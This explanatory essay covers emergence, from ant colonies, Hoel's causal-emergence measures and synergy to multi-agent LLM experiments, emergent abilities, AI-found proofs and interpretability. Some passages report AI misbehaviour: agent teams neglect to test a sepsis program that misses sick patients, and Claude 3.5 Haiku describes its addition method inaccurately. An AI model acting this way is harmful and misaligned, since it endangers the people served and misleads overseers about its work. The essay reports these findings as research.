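It would be very odd if everything a colony did had two causes, the ants and the colony as a whole, as a death can when two bullets strike the victim at the same instant. Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017) describes the problem as double-counting, because causal power at two scales would be twice as much as is needed.

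One reply is that the shortage is just the present state of the ants and stores, so it causes whatever they cause. Kim was willing to accept roughly this. The drawback is that countless other arrangements of ants would also count as a shortage, so "shortage" becomes a label for many different physical causes and adds no causal power of its own.

Another reply is that the same four steps would also deprive an ant of any influence, since an ant consists of cells and cells consist of molecules. In *Causal Emergence 2.0*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2025) describes the problem as causal powers seeming to "drain away" to the smallest scale. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that ants are real causes and colonies aren't.

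Kim accepted that a whole can do things that none of its parts can do alone. For example, a ten-kilogram table can crush something that would survive the weight of any one of its legs. Experiments can show whether a colony has effects beyond those of its ants taken one at a time, but not whether it has effects beyond those of all its ants in their actual arrangement, because nobody can change the colony while keeping the ants and their arrangement the same.

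### Why one domino stays up

Hofstadter addresses this question in *I Am a Strange Loop* with a computer made of dominoes, in which one domino never falls because the number being tested, 641, is prime. He grants, in a passage quoted in Nenu's *Douglas Hofstadter's Gödelian Philosophy of Mind* (2022), that the local laws of physics "take care of everything on their own". He still says that the primality of 641 plays a causal role, because the most efficient and illuminating explanation depends on it. Maden's *Do Neurons Push Thoughts Around?* (2025) compares this to saying that a gas's temperature moves a piston, although billions of molecules do the pushing.

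Nenu suspects that Hofstadter has confused reasons with causes. Hofstadter wanted to explain how a self could push particles around in a brain, but a mathematical fact can't push anything, because nothing happens among numbers. Nenu also thinks that explanations of this kind are ordinary. For example, a chess position might have a white bishop in the middle of the board although the two pawns that hem in its starting square have never moved. White still has all eight pawns, so the bishop can't be a promoted pawn. No legal game leads to this position, and we can see why without trying any sequence of moves.

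Nenu considers Hofstadter ultimately a reductionist, and his mental causation a "fairytale" that helps us understand. By contrast, the reviewer in Physics World's *Going loopy over consciousness* finds the domino argument inescapable and regrets that Hofstadter later disowns it by saying consciousness can't push matter around. He objects that physical laws can't push anything either, since they are only predictions and explanations.

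Loading 643 instead of 641 would make many dominoes behave differently, but the one in question would still stand, because 643 is also prime. Loading 642 would make it fall. We can't make 641 stop being prime, but we can change the machine's physical setting, and this domino stands or falls depending on whether the setting represents a prime number.

Many philosophers of science, including Dennett, count something as a cause if changing it would change the effect. By that standard, a colony-level property can be a cause. In the model of raider ants leaving a hot nest, it makes no difference which ants are agitated as long as their share stays the same, but raising that share can make the colony leave. Kim held a stronger view of causes, on which a cause must actually produce the effect. Hofstadter's example doesn't show that primality is a cause in Kim's sense.

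### Effective information

Hoel and his colleagues have tried since 2013 to measure how much difference a system's states make at each level of description. Their original measure, effective information, is the number of bits that the present state gives about the next one when an experimenter sets the system to each possible state equally often:

effective information = uncertainty about the next state − average uncertainty that remains once we know the present state.

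Two equally likely possibilities amount to 1 bit of uncertainty, eight to 3 bits, and seven to about 2.81.

Hoel's *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) gives an example of a system with eight states. The system moves at random among the first seven, possibly staying in the same one, but never leaves the eighth once it is there. The first seven states could represent arrangements of a calm colony whose ants keep changing places, and the eighth an alarmed colony frozen in one arrangement.

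If we set the system to each state equally often, all eight next states are equally likely, which gives 3 bits of uncertainty. Knowing that the system is in the eighth state removes all the uncertainty, but knowing that it is in one of the other seven leaves 2.81 bits. The average uncertainty left is 7/8 × 2.81, or about 2.46 bits, so the effective information is about 0.54 bits. If we instead treat the first seven states as one group and the eighth as another, each group always leads to itself, so knowing the present group gives 1 bit about the next. Hoel calls this gain, from about 0.54 bits to 1 bit, "causal emergence".

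The gain doesn't require randomness. Hoel also gives the example of a network of six logic gates that has 2.43 bits of effective information when described gate by gate and 3 bits when described in larger units. Many different states of the gates lead to the same next state, and grouping removes these duplicates.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, replied that the result comes from changing the test between the two levels. If the eight states are set equally often, the system is in the group of seven 7/8 of the time. Hoel's calculation for the two groups puts it there half the time. Applying each test to both descriptions gives the following figures.

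| How often the experimenter sets each state | Eight separate states | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight states equally often | 0.54 bits | 0.54 bits |
| Each of the two groups equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Hoel compares the top left figure with the bottom right one. Grouping gains nothing within either row, and Aaronson points out that it never could, because anyone who knows the exact state can work out which group it belongs to.

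Hoel's defence is that we should test each level in its own terms. To find out whether a switch controls a lamp, people turn it on about as often as off, without counting how many arrangements of atoms correspond to each position. He says in *A primer on causal emergence*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, that Aaronson's criticisms seem to reflect a misunderstanding of the theory. The defence describes well how people run experiments, but it means the extra half a bit depends on the experimenter's choices as well as on the system.

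*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique from the California Institute of Technology, also objects that setting a large-scale variable can be ambiguous. In the fire ant experiments, for instance, what the foragers collected depended on which ants the researchers starved, so "make the colony hungry" could describe several different interventions.

### Hoel's revised theory

Hoel's 2025 theory replaces effective information with measures based on two older ideas, sufficiency and necessity. A cause's sufficiency is the probability of the effect given that cause. Its necessity is 1 minus the probability that the effect would happen without the cause. Hoel averages each over the whole system, adds the two averages and subtracts 1, which gives a score between 0 and 1.

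Applying his definitions to the earlier eight-state example gives an average sufficiency of 0.25, because most states lead to any particular next state only one time in seven. The average necessity is 0.89, so the score is 0.14. For the two groups, sufficiency, necessity and the score are all 1. The groups' score stays at 1 however the experimenter divides the trials between them, as long as both get some. This answers much of Aaronson's objection, since no way of dividing the trials among all eight states raises the states' score to 1.

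It remains true, as a weaker point, that the comparison changes the effect as well as the cause. The third state, for example, is a poor guide to exactly which state comes next, but it guarantees that the next state will be one of the seven. It is sufficient for that broader effect but not necessary, because any of the other six would also produce it. Hoel makes a similar point about a thermostat that reads 20°C. The temperature of the room is necessary for that reading, but the exact positions and speeds of the air molecules aren't, since many other arrangements would give the same reading.

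The original theory picked out a single best scale, which could exclude the level below it. In the new theory, each scale can contribute. In this example, the separate states contribute 0.14 and the grouping adds the other 0.86. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) develops the idea of a hierarchy of scales that all contribute to how a system works. Hoel accepts that the larger scales may be fully reducible to the smallest one, and that the gain from grouping disappears if every state always leads to its own distinct next state.

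Kim could accept these numbers too, because they measure how well a description isolates what makes a difference, while he was asking what produces the effect. They also don't measure purpose, since the eight-state system has no goal.

### Information that only the whole has

In *Reconciling emergences* (2020), Rosas and colleagues avoid having to choose a grouping. They look for synergy, which is information about the future that the parts hold jointly but not separately. For example, suppose two lamps each go on or off at random every second, but the pair either always matches or always differs. Watching one lamp doesn't help predict what either will do next, but watching both shows whether they will match in the next second, which is one bit of information.

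A practical test compares how well a summary of the whole system predicts its own future with how well the parts predict it separately:

score = information from the summary − sum of the information from each part.

A positive score is evidence of synergy, but a negative score doesn't rule synergy out, because when several parts carry the same information, the formula subtracts it once for each part.

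This approach works on recordings of systems that nobody can experiment on, but "cause" then means only that one thing helps to predict another. Hoel objects that such measures depend on how much the system happened to vary. In a ring of devices that each copy their neighbour, every device controls the next. If they all start at 0 every time, nothing varies, and a measure based on recordings detects no information.

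### Ten agents guess a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used this approach to study language-model agents, programs in which a language model decides what to do. In the main experiment, ten agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 played a guessing game. In each round every agent proposed a whole number, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see each other's guesses and didn't know the size of the group. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

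Agents that all reason alike do badly at making their guesses add up to a target. If ten agents always make the same guess as each other, the total is a multiple of ten. With a target of 247, they might alternate between 250 and 240 forever. To reach the target, some agents have to keep their guesses while others change theirs, without being told which of them should change.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three sets of instructions. Some agents got only the rules. Others also got a persona, with a name, occupation, personality and values. The rest got a persona and an instruction to "think about what other agents might do".

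Groups in all three conditions showed signs of synergy, but the evidence comes from pooling many groups. On the test that summarizes each group by its total error, only about 3.5% of groups gave a significant result on their own, which is less than the 5% or so that chance alone would normally produce.

The instructions had a clearer effect on how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. The guesses had essentially no predictive power with the rules alone or with personas alone, but clearly had some when agents also had to think about the others. Groups whose agents had to do this also most often had members with lasting differences in how they guessed. Three agents' guesses predicted little more than those of the best pair among them, so Riedl attributes the structure mainly to alignment between pairs.

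Success rates didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, so more joint structure didn't clearly bring more wins. However, Riedl found that synergy was associated with success when agents' guesses also carried a good deal of shared information. He studied only one game, and he warns against treating synergy as a sign of sophisticated cognition or consciousness.

The groups pursued a goal in the feedback sense, because they adjusted their guesses when the total was wrong. Unlike an ant colony, though, they had the goal written into every agent's instructions and relied on the experimenter's program to add up the guesses and report whether the total was too high or too low.

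### An idle server that nobody wanted

A group can also have an effect that none of its members intends. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each to complete on either of two simulated servers. Each agent aimed only to complete its own job, and none directed the others.

In one test, nine agents had jobs to finish and only one round was left. Server A had room for six jobs and server B for two, so at most eight jobs could finish. A had recently recovered from a failure, but an outdated report still listed it as unavailable. The researchers told the agents that a recovery would last, then showed them a record of a successful request to A. In all 24 such groups running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, every agent chose A, so only six jobs finished in each group and B went unused.

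The agents drew a correct conclusion from correct evidence. With the other eight at A, an agent had a 6 in 9 chance of finishing there and would have been certain to finish at B. But they all had the same prompt, and nothing assigned any particular agent to go elsewhere.

The researchers then gave each agent a number without saying how to use it. In some groups every agent got the same number, and in others each got a different one. With two other models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, giving agents different numbers spread the requests over both servers, and more jobs finished. But the overall rate at which agents chose each server barely changed.

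The way agents coordinate can change how many jobs they finish, even if each agent's own record looks the same. Suppose, as a simplified case, that each of nine agents chooses A seven times out of nine and B otherwise. If they all make the same choice each time, they finish six jobs when they choose A and two when they choose B, for an average of about 5.1. If exactly seven choose A and two choose B each time, they always finish eight.

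The pattern of choices across the group therefore makes a difference that we would miss if we studied the agents one at a time. This doesn't refute Kim, because the pattern is just the nine choices taken together. Keeping server B idle wasn't the group's purpose either, because if someone had sent B a request, nothing in the group would have worked to make it idle again.

### Teams with someone in charge

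A team with a shared goal and a manager won't necessarily behave as one of its members would alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, all running on the same Claude model. In each team, a project manager divided the task into eight parts and gave each part to a coder.

One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because catching 95% meant treating at least 27 of the 100 test patients at $4,000 each. Sending a patient home cost $500, so the average would be at least $1,445. Each program therefore had to trade off lives against money.

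The teams' programs usually caught fewer cases. Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, had a gap of about 59 percentage points, compared with 35 for Opus 4.6 and about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. But greater ability didn't consistently widen the gap. On another task, recommending popular news articles while avoiding misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

In the transcripts, agents in teams were less likely to test the whole sepsis program, to notice that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. It seems to explain the teams' programs better than a greater concern for money, which the programs alone might suggest. Across the models, the estimated gap on the sepsis task was 24 points, and it fell to 4 once the researchers controlled for those three behaviours. The same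 behaviours explained less of the gap on the news task.

Group chats and reviews of each other's work didn't reliably help. On the sepsis task, neither did telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down the safety requirements for the whole system, and one coder became responsible for meeting them, with the power to change any part of the program. The original teams already had someone to divide the work, but no one whose job was to check what the parts did together.

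### Teams with no shared goal

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied agents that each served a different person and had no common goal. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for running AI models, and the budget was too small for all their jobs. Paliskara and colleagues compared these agents with a single agent that served everybody. They call the single agent a "coordinator", but it has no other agents to direct, so it isn't a central controller.

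With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Messages didn't always help. In a simulated clinic with a full calendar, Opus 5 agents that could message each other found appointments for urgent patients, and rebooked the patients they displaced, 69.5% of the time. Without messages, they succeeded 81% of the time, perhaps partly because they could still read shared notes.

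Unlike the harvester ants that cleared away toothpicks, the teams that shared a budget didn't make up for their shortfalls. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen, and the larger teams scored lower. The agents knew about their own users' jobs, but they had no signal like the ants' rate of meetings to prompt more of them to act when valuable work was going undone.

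Paliskara and colleagues tested whether a central controller would help by adding a team lead, an extra agent that directed the others and had no jobs of its own. Claude teams with a lead did better than those without one at every size. When the researchers also told the lead to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight people did better than the single agent.

Other settings show that a lead is neither always necessary nor always enough. Opus 5 agents competing to get software changes approved before a deadline did about as well without a lead as with one, once they all knew the order of priority. In the clinic, giving every agent stricter instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 groups without a lead from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the single agent.

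Agents that ordered food or booked trips for a group failed differently, often completing the order before reading a message about what somebody wanted. When the researchers reran Opus 5 teams that had failed, 45.5% succeeded with no changes. Allowing only a lead to complete the order made almost no difference, at 47.4%. Requiring each agent to read its messages before completing the order raised the figure to 73.1%. This requirement is a local rule, much like an ant's response to a scent mark, and it gives no agent authority over the others.

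## Abilities called emergent in large language models

The agents in these teams ran on large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word. Researchers often call abilities of such models "emergent", usually meaning that smaller models lack them and larger ones have them. Hofstadter was instead comparing two descriptions of the same colony, one in terms of ants and one in terms of teams and symbols. A colony could have weakly emergent knowledge however gradually it grew, and a model could start to pass a test at a certain size without any new organisation inside it.

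### A sudden improvement at addition

Most academic papers on emergent abilities use a definition that Jason Wei and colleagues published in 2022, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025). Under this definition, an ability is emergent if larger models have it, smaller models lack it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Wei and colleagues listed 137 such abilities.

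One of the best-known abilities called emergent is adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, got 1% of the sums right. A model with 13 billion got 8% right, and one with 175 billion got 80%. These figures come from an early generation of models, and leading models now prove new theorems. The figures still matter because they started an argument about what a jump in a test score means.

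The last two models differ in size by a factor of 13, so the three scores can't show whether the ability appeared abruptly somewhere in that gap or grew steadily across it.

### How steady progress can look like a jump

In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied that some of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. A sum usually counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a five-digit answer entirely right with probability p⁵.

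| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 of 5 | 3% |
| 80% | 4 of 5 | 33% |
| 95% | 4.75 of 5 | 77% |

The middle column rises steadily and then levels off, while the last column seems to show a model that could hardly add and then learned how. Longer answers exaggerate the effect. For ten-digit answers, the chances in the last column would be 0.1%, 11% and 60%.

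We can also reverse the calculation to estimate per-digit accuracy from the 2022 scores. If the answers had four digits, scores of 1%, 8% and 80% would correspond to about 32%, 53% and 95% accuracy per digit. The model would already have been getting about a third of the digits right when it seemed unable to add. A small test can miss this early progress, because a model that gets 1% of sums right will score zero on a 100-question test more than a third of the time.

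Schaeffer's argument is that a jump in the score doesn't imply a sudden change inside the model. The stricter score is still valid, and the jump in usefulness is real, because someone adding up a bill needs all the digits to be right. The argument also depends on the digits being roughly independent, which they aren't if a model hasn't yet learned to carry. A model that learned carrying all at once would improve on several digits together, so even the digit-by-digit score would jump.

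### What later work upheld

In a 2026 revision of their survey, Berti and colleagues report that finer scores smooth out some of the jumps, as Schaeffer said, but not others. Some of the evidence for the remaining jumps comes from training the same model several times from different random starting points. The runs can split into a group with the ability and a group without it, and few fall in between.

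Averaging over such runs can hide a jump. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and the others 5%. If two runs in ten succeed at one size and seven in ten at a larger size, the average rises from 22% to 64.5%, although no single run scores near either figure. So the shape of the average curve doesn't prove whether learning was gradual or sudden. A flat curve can also mislead, since a model may be getting better at some questions and worse at others.

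Other researchers have disputed whether the abilities are unpredictable. One group attributed many of them to two familiar advantages of larger models, which learn better from examples in a prompt and gain more from training to follow instructions. Forecasters have also found better methods than extrapolating test scores. One method is to predict test performance from the model's average error in predicting the next word, although that relationship can break down when the test differs from the training text. Another is to sample a small model's answers repeatedly until one is right, which reveals success rates far too low for an ordinary test to detect.

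Unpredictability is therefore a weak basis for defining emergence, because an ability would stop being emergent as soon as someone could forecast it. The 35-user limit on Hofstadter's time-sharing computer might have surprised its programmers, but the limit didn't change when someone worked out the formula for it.

By 2026, Berti and colleagues had concluded that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the older scientific sense. They think researchers should look inside the model for a compact mechanism that explains the ability. For most of the 137 abilities, nobody has yet done this.

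### A stricter test

The survey took this standard from Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), *Large Language Models and Emergence*. Mitchell developed Copycat with Hofstadter, and the paper brings the word "emergence" much closer to his use of it. To call an ability emergent, a researcher must identify coarse-grained variables inside the model that predict its behaviour. These variables must also "screen off" the details, meaning that once they are known, knowing the individual connections does not improve the prediction.

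For addition, one candidate would be a pattern of activity that represents carrying a one. Researchers couldn't confirm this from a score of 80%. They would have to find the pattern, show that switching it on or off changes the answer in the right way, and show that the rest of the network's activity adds little to their predictions.

Krakauer and colleagues say that the word "emergent" usually fits when at least some of five conditions hold. Under "scaling", adding more parts of the same kind produces a new organisation with a simpler description, as when many molecules flow as a fluid. Under "criticality", the organisation changes rapidly at a threshold, as when water freezes. "Compression" means that the system itself uses a shorter summary of its information. "Novel bases" are building blocks that the system discovers and combines to encode many other things, as letters are combined into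 words. "Generalisation" means that what the system learned on one task works on different ones.

Krakauer and colleagues think a sudden jump in a model's score only superficially resembles criticality. When physicists cool water, they change one number, the temperature. A language model's "scale" is also plotted as one number, but it stands for billions of interdependent parameters and a vast, highly structured body of text. People don't use the word "emergence" for a program that suddenly works once its programmer writes the last loop.

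### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish two sources of order. In a "knowledge-out" system, complex structure results from many simple, nearly identical parts following simple rules. A quartz crystal, for example, produces a voltage when squeezed because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are arranged, and nobody designed or selected the atoms for that purpose. In a "knowledge-in" system, the order comes largely from a rich environment, through evolution, learning or training. Organisms, brains, economies and language models are knowledge-in systems.

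Krakauer and colleagues list insect trails under knowledge-in, even though ants following simple rules produce complicated colony behavior, which might suggest knowledge-out. They do so because evolution in a complex environment shaped the way each ant lays and follows scent.

Under this classification, training alone can't rule out emergence in language models, because natural selection would then rule it out for ant trails too. Krakauer and colleagues accept that knowledge-in systems can have emergent properties, but they ask for more evidence because training might have put in the good performance piece by piece. If training gave a model a separate response for every situation, there would be nothing to coarse-grain.

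The two cases still differ greatly in degree. The formula for how Argentine ants choose between two branches of a bridge has two adjustable numbers, which are the same for every ant. The largest model in the addition example had 175 billion, and training adjusted each one separately. So it is much easier to see what interaction adds to the ants' individual rules than to separate what a model's organisation adds from what its training supplied.

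### Doing more with less

Krakauer and colleagues separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence. A calculator is far better than people at arithmetic, but it can't adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. They say intelligence means using a few coarse-grained ideas to solve a broad range of problems with little effort, often by analogy. For example, physicists use the inverse-square law for gravity, electric charge, sound and light.

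Their example of intelligence is a gifted mathematician, whom they describe as an analogy-making system with rather poor calculators. Such a person does "more with less", while a system that needs new ideas for each new set of problems does "more with more". In September 2025 they judged that language models had at best shown emergent capability, and that emergent intelligence was unproven. They saw little reason to expect it from models that developers had trained to beat one benchmark after another.

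They also argue that a person can reorganise how her brain represents a task within minutes of hearing a short explanation, whereas a monkey needs long training to reach a similar state. They say that nobody has demonstrated such rapid reorganisation in a language model. Language models do change their behaviour at once when a user explains a new task, without any change to their parameters, but we don't yet know whether the explanation also reorganises their internal activity in a comparable way.

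### Two proofs from late 2026

Mathematics has since become a hard test of capability. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation is NP-hard, so there is almost certainly no fast way to do it.

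On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) after running several independent checkers.

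These results answer one doubt that Krakauer and colleagues raised, that models might succeed by recalling similar examples from their training data, because no training data contained a proof of either statement. The comparison with calculators is also weaker now, because a calculator carries out a known method, and nobody knew a method for these problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" in text messages that her husband, Aaronson, posted on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*.

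But Krakauer and colleagues had expected language models to surpass people at many tasks, and suggested that some problems might require brute force. They judge intelligence by its economy. Moshkovitz found the paper impossible to read without AI help, and she suspects a more natural proof exists. In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador compares Claude's approach to that of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by searching much further ahead than a person can.

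### Is a long proof a wasteful one?

The length of the Riemann proof is poor evidence of waste. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. He later called this a joke and gave the length as 60,000 pages, according to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026). He also said that he had made the proof long on purpose and that most of it was probably unnecessary.

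Within a week, Anthropic researchers working with Claude had rewritten the 17 million lines as about 76,000. Jay (2026) adds in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers who tried to delete unused code automatically could remove only about 8%. The rest of the reduction required finding shorter ways to do the same work, which is closer to what Krakauer and colleagues mean by economy. Because people took part, the rewrite doesn't show what Claude would have done alone.

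The proof also relied on an analogy. Alpöge has said that he steered the work towards a method Sergei Stepanov had used on a related problem. Stepanov's method counts some zeros of a function several times. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so if each one counts ten times, there can be at most ten of them. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repeated counting, so Alpöge and Claude replaced it with long chains of "theta lifts", a known type of transformation. Claude suggested how long the chains should be. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) lists these chains among the tools for the proof's one hard estimate. The same argument also proves a generalised form of the hypothesis that covers infinitely many related functions.

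This is limited evidence of the analogy-making that Krakauer and colleagues had found unproven, because it rests on one participant's account and a mathematician chose the analogy. Zador's map of the proof is harder to interpret. It places the steps in 12 fields of mathematics, more than for any of the other four proofs he mapped, and 29% of the links between steps join different fields. A mind that sees what distant subjects have in common would produce many such links, but so would a very wide search.

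Style is easier to see in proofs of easier mathematics. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had three models prove all 465 propositions in Euclid's *Elements*, using only the definitions, axioms and earlier propositions. Human proofs in a standard English translation averaged 314 words, while GPT-6 Astra's averaged 375, Claude Opus 4.6's 568 and Claude Fable 5.1's 702. About 40% of the models' citations were to definitions and axioms, compared with 13% in the human proofs.

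A theorem works much like a coarse-grained variable, because a mathematician can use it without thinking about its proof. Models that go back to the foundations use this shortcut less. But part of the difference arises because Li and colleagues told the models to list everything they used, while Euclid leaves many obvious steps unstated. About two thirds of Opus's proofs and 87% of Fable's followed the same route as the human proof, but at a different level of detail.

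It would also be unfair to compare an AI's first proof with a human proof that generations of mathematicians have polished. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), Terence Tao describes how a field slowly replaces a result's "first proof" with its "right proof" and connects it to neighbouring results. He points out that AI tools learned from the results of this work. That supports the label "knowledge-in", although human mathematicians learn from them too.

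Mathematicians' understanding of the Riemann hypothesis has so far lagged behind its proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Krakauer and colleagues count the ability to pass on a solution in a few words as a mark of human intelligence, and the proof did badly by that measure when it appeared. This could change quickly as people and models explain the proof.

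A short, beautiful proof wouldn't show that the model that found it was efficient, because the model could have found it through an enormous blind search. A model could also write millions of needless lines containing only a few good ideas. Researchers could test for efficiency by teaching a model a new idea from one of these proofs and measuring how much less computation it then needs on unrelated problems. A large reduction across many problems would be evidence that the model was doing more with less. To show that this intelligence was emergent in Krakauer and colleagues' sense, researchers would also have to find the coarse-grained variables inside the network that produced the reduction.

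## Inside trained networks: where the colony picture fits and fails

Coarse-grained variables are hard to find inside a language model because nobody put them there. Anthropic explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that people don't program its Claude models directly; the models learn their own strategies during training, and even the developers can't read them at first. A user of Winograd's SHRDLU could ask why it had picked up a pyramid and get an answer from its stored goals, but a language model's network has no such list of goals.

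A trained language model is a network of units and weights. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, and passes on a number that depends on the total. The units form layers, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next word or part of a word. The code that runs these steps is short, and the same code could run a model that wrote only nonsense. The two models would differ only in their weights, billions of numbers that nobody chose one by one. A trained network is like Hofstadter's colony in that no line of its program specifies what it does as a whole.

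### More features than units

Single units are a poor guide to what a network represents. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that a typical unit does many seemingly unrelated jobs. One likely reason is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units. It represents each concept with a feature, which is a pattern of activity across many units.

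For example, we can plot the activity of two units as a point on a sheet of paper, with the first unit's activity measured across and the second's up. Three arrows from the centre, 120 degrees apart, can then stand for three features, such as rain, music and money.

| Feature | Activity of unit 1 | Activity of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 1 | 0 |
| Music | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Money | −0.5 | −0.87 |

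To check for a feature, a later unit multiplies the two activities by that feature's two numbers and adds the results. If a text is only about music, the check for music gives 1, and the checks for rain and money each give −0.5. If the later units treat negative results as zero, all three answers are right. Neither of the original units could provide these answers alone, because unit 1 has the same activity for music as for money, and unit 2 has the same activity for rain as when none of the three features is present.

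The scheme breaks down when features coincide. With rain at full strength and music at half strength, the check for rain gives 0.75 and the check for music gives 0, so the network misses the music. But if each feature occurs in 1% of texts, independently of the others, two or more will coincide in only about 3 texts in 10,000, so the network can represent a third feature with very few errors. Larger networks can represent far more features, because two random directions among 1,000 units typically overlap by only about 0.03, compared with 0.5 here.

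Hofstadter's caste distribution holds knowledge in a similar way, since no single ant has it. But information doesn't become active just by being spread out. A hologram spreads each part of its image over the whole plate, and nobody thinks it has aims. To resemble Hofstadter's active symbols, features would also have to trigger one another.

### A separate correction for every weight

Other parts of the colony picture don't fit. Ants wander, join and leave teams, and get information from the few nestmates they happen to meet, while a network's units stay in place and always get input from the same units. Given the same text, the network calculates essentially the same probabilities, and randomness is used only afterwards, when a program draws the next word. Mitchell argued that colonies need randomness to explore, but a trained network can do its calculations without any.

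Attention is the closest equivalent to ants meeting. Parts of the network called attention heads compare the current place in the text with earlier places and copy information from those that match best. But an attention head can draw on thousands of earlier words at once, while an ant can smell only what is nearby.

Training has even less in common with a colony. Take a network of two units in a row. The first multiplies its input x by a weight w₁, and the second multiplies the result by w₂, so the output is y = w₂ × w₁ × x. If x is 2, w₁ is 0.5 and w₂ is 3, the output is 3. If the right answer is 5, the network has missed by 2, and the error score, which is the square of the miss, is 4. The training program then works out how fast this score would change if each weight changed slightly on its own:

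for w₁: 2 × (y − 5) × w₂ × x = −24

for w₂: 2 × (y − 5) × w₁ × x = −4

Both results are negative, so raising either weight would reduce the error, and raising w₁ would reduce it six times as fast. If the program raises the weights by a hundredth of these amounts, w₁ becomes 0.74 and w₂ becomes 3.04. The output rises to about 4.5, and the error falls from 4 to about 0.25.

The program turns one score for the whole network into a different correction for each weight. The standard method, backpropagation, does this for billions of weights in one backward pass from the output. The correction for w₁ depends on w₂, which belongs to another unit. To correct herself this way, an ant would need to know how every ant she influenced would pass that influence on. When foraging goes badly in a real colony, fewer ants return and so fewer leave, but no process calculates how much each ant contributed to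 the shortfall.

Brains may be closer to networks than to colonies on this point. Neuroscientists have long objected that backpropagation isn't biologically plausible. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher at Google, replies in the chapter "Ourselves" of *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that researchers have devised more plausible versions of the method and found some evidence of such learning rules in brains. If he is right, Hofstadter's comparison between colonies and brains leaves out something important, because brains would have a way to assign credit and blame that colonies lack.

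### A designer who sets targets but not methods

A language model has no central controller that directs its other parts while it runs. The software that runs the layers in sequence does not plan what they will calculate. But the model does have designers. Its developers choose the training text and the target, which at first is to predict the next word. Later, they reward some kinds of answer over others, which shapes the character that users meet.

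The developers don't specify how the model reaches these targets. Krakauer and colleagues discuss a network that learned only from sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, yet formed an internal representation of the board. They think there is only weak evidence that the network uses this representation to predict moves, and they cite another study that described the network as a large "bag of heuristics". Whether it uses the representation or a collection of heuristics, no programmer specified that method.

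Lindsey and colleagues found a similarly unplanned method when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Some features represented a rough total near 92, while others used the 6 and the 9 to represent a final digit of 5, and the two combined to give 95. Asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. It had learned to add and to explain addition separately, so its explanation did not accurately describe how it added.

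Lindsey and colleagues compare training to evolution, because both are simple processes that produce intricate mechanisms. In both, mechanisms survive because of their results, however they achieve them. But natural selection keeps random changes that happen to help, rather than calculating corrections as training does. A small random change to n weights typically makes only about 1/√n as much progress as the best change of the same size, or about a thousandth as much with a million weights. Half of such changes make things worse. Selection makes up for this with large populations and a lot of time.

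Natural selection and training also differ in what they can adjust. Selection changes genes, and the ants in a colony share most of theirs, so it can't easily give each worker a different rule, whereas training adjusts every weight separately. Training is also directed by people, who can retrain a model with a different target if they dislike the result. Nobody directs selection in this way. A model's designers have purposes in the ordinary sense, but the model may acquire aims that they didn't intend.

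### A rhyme planned before the line

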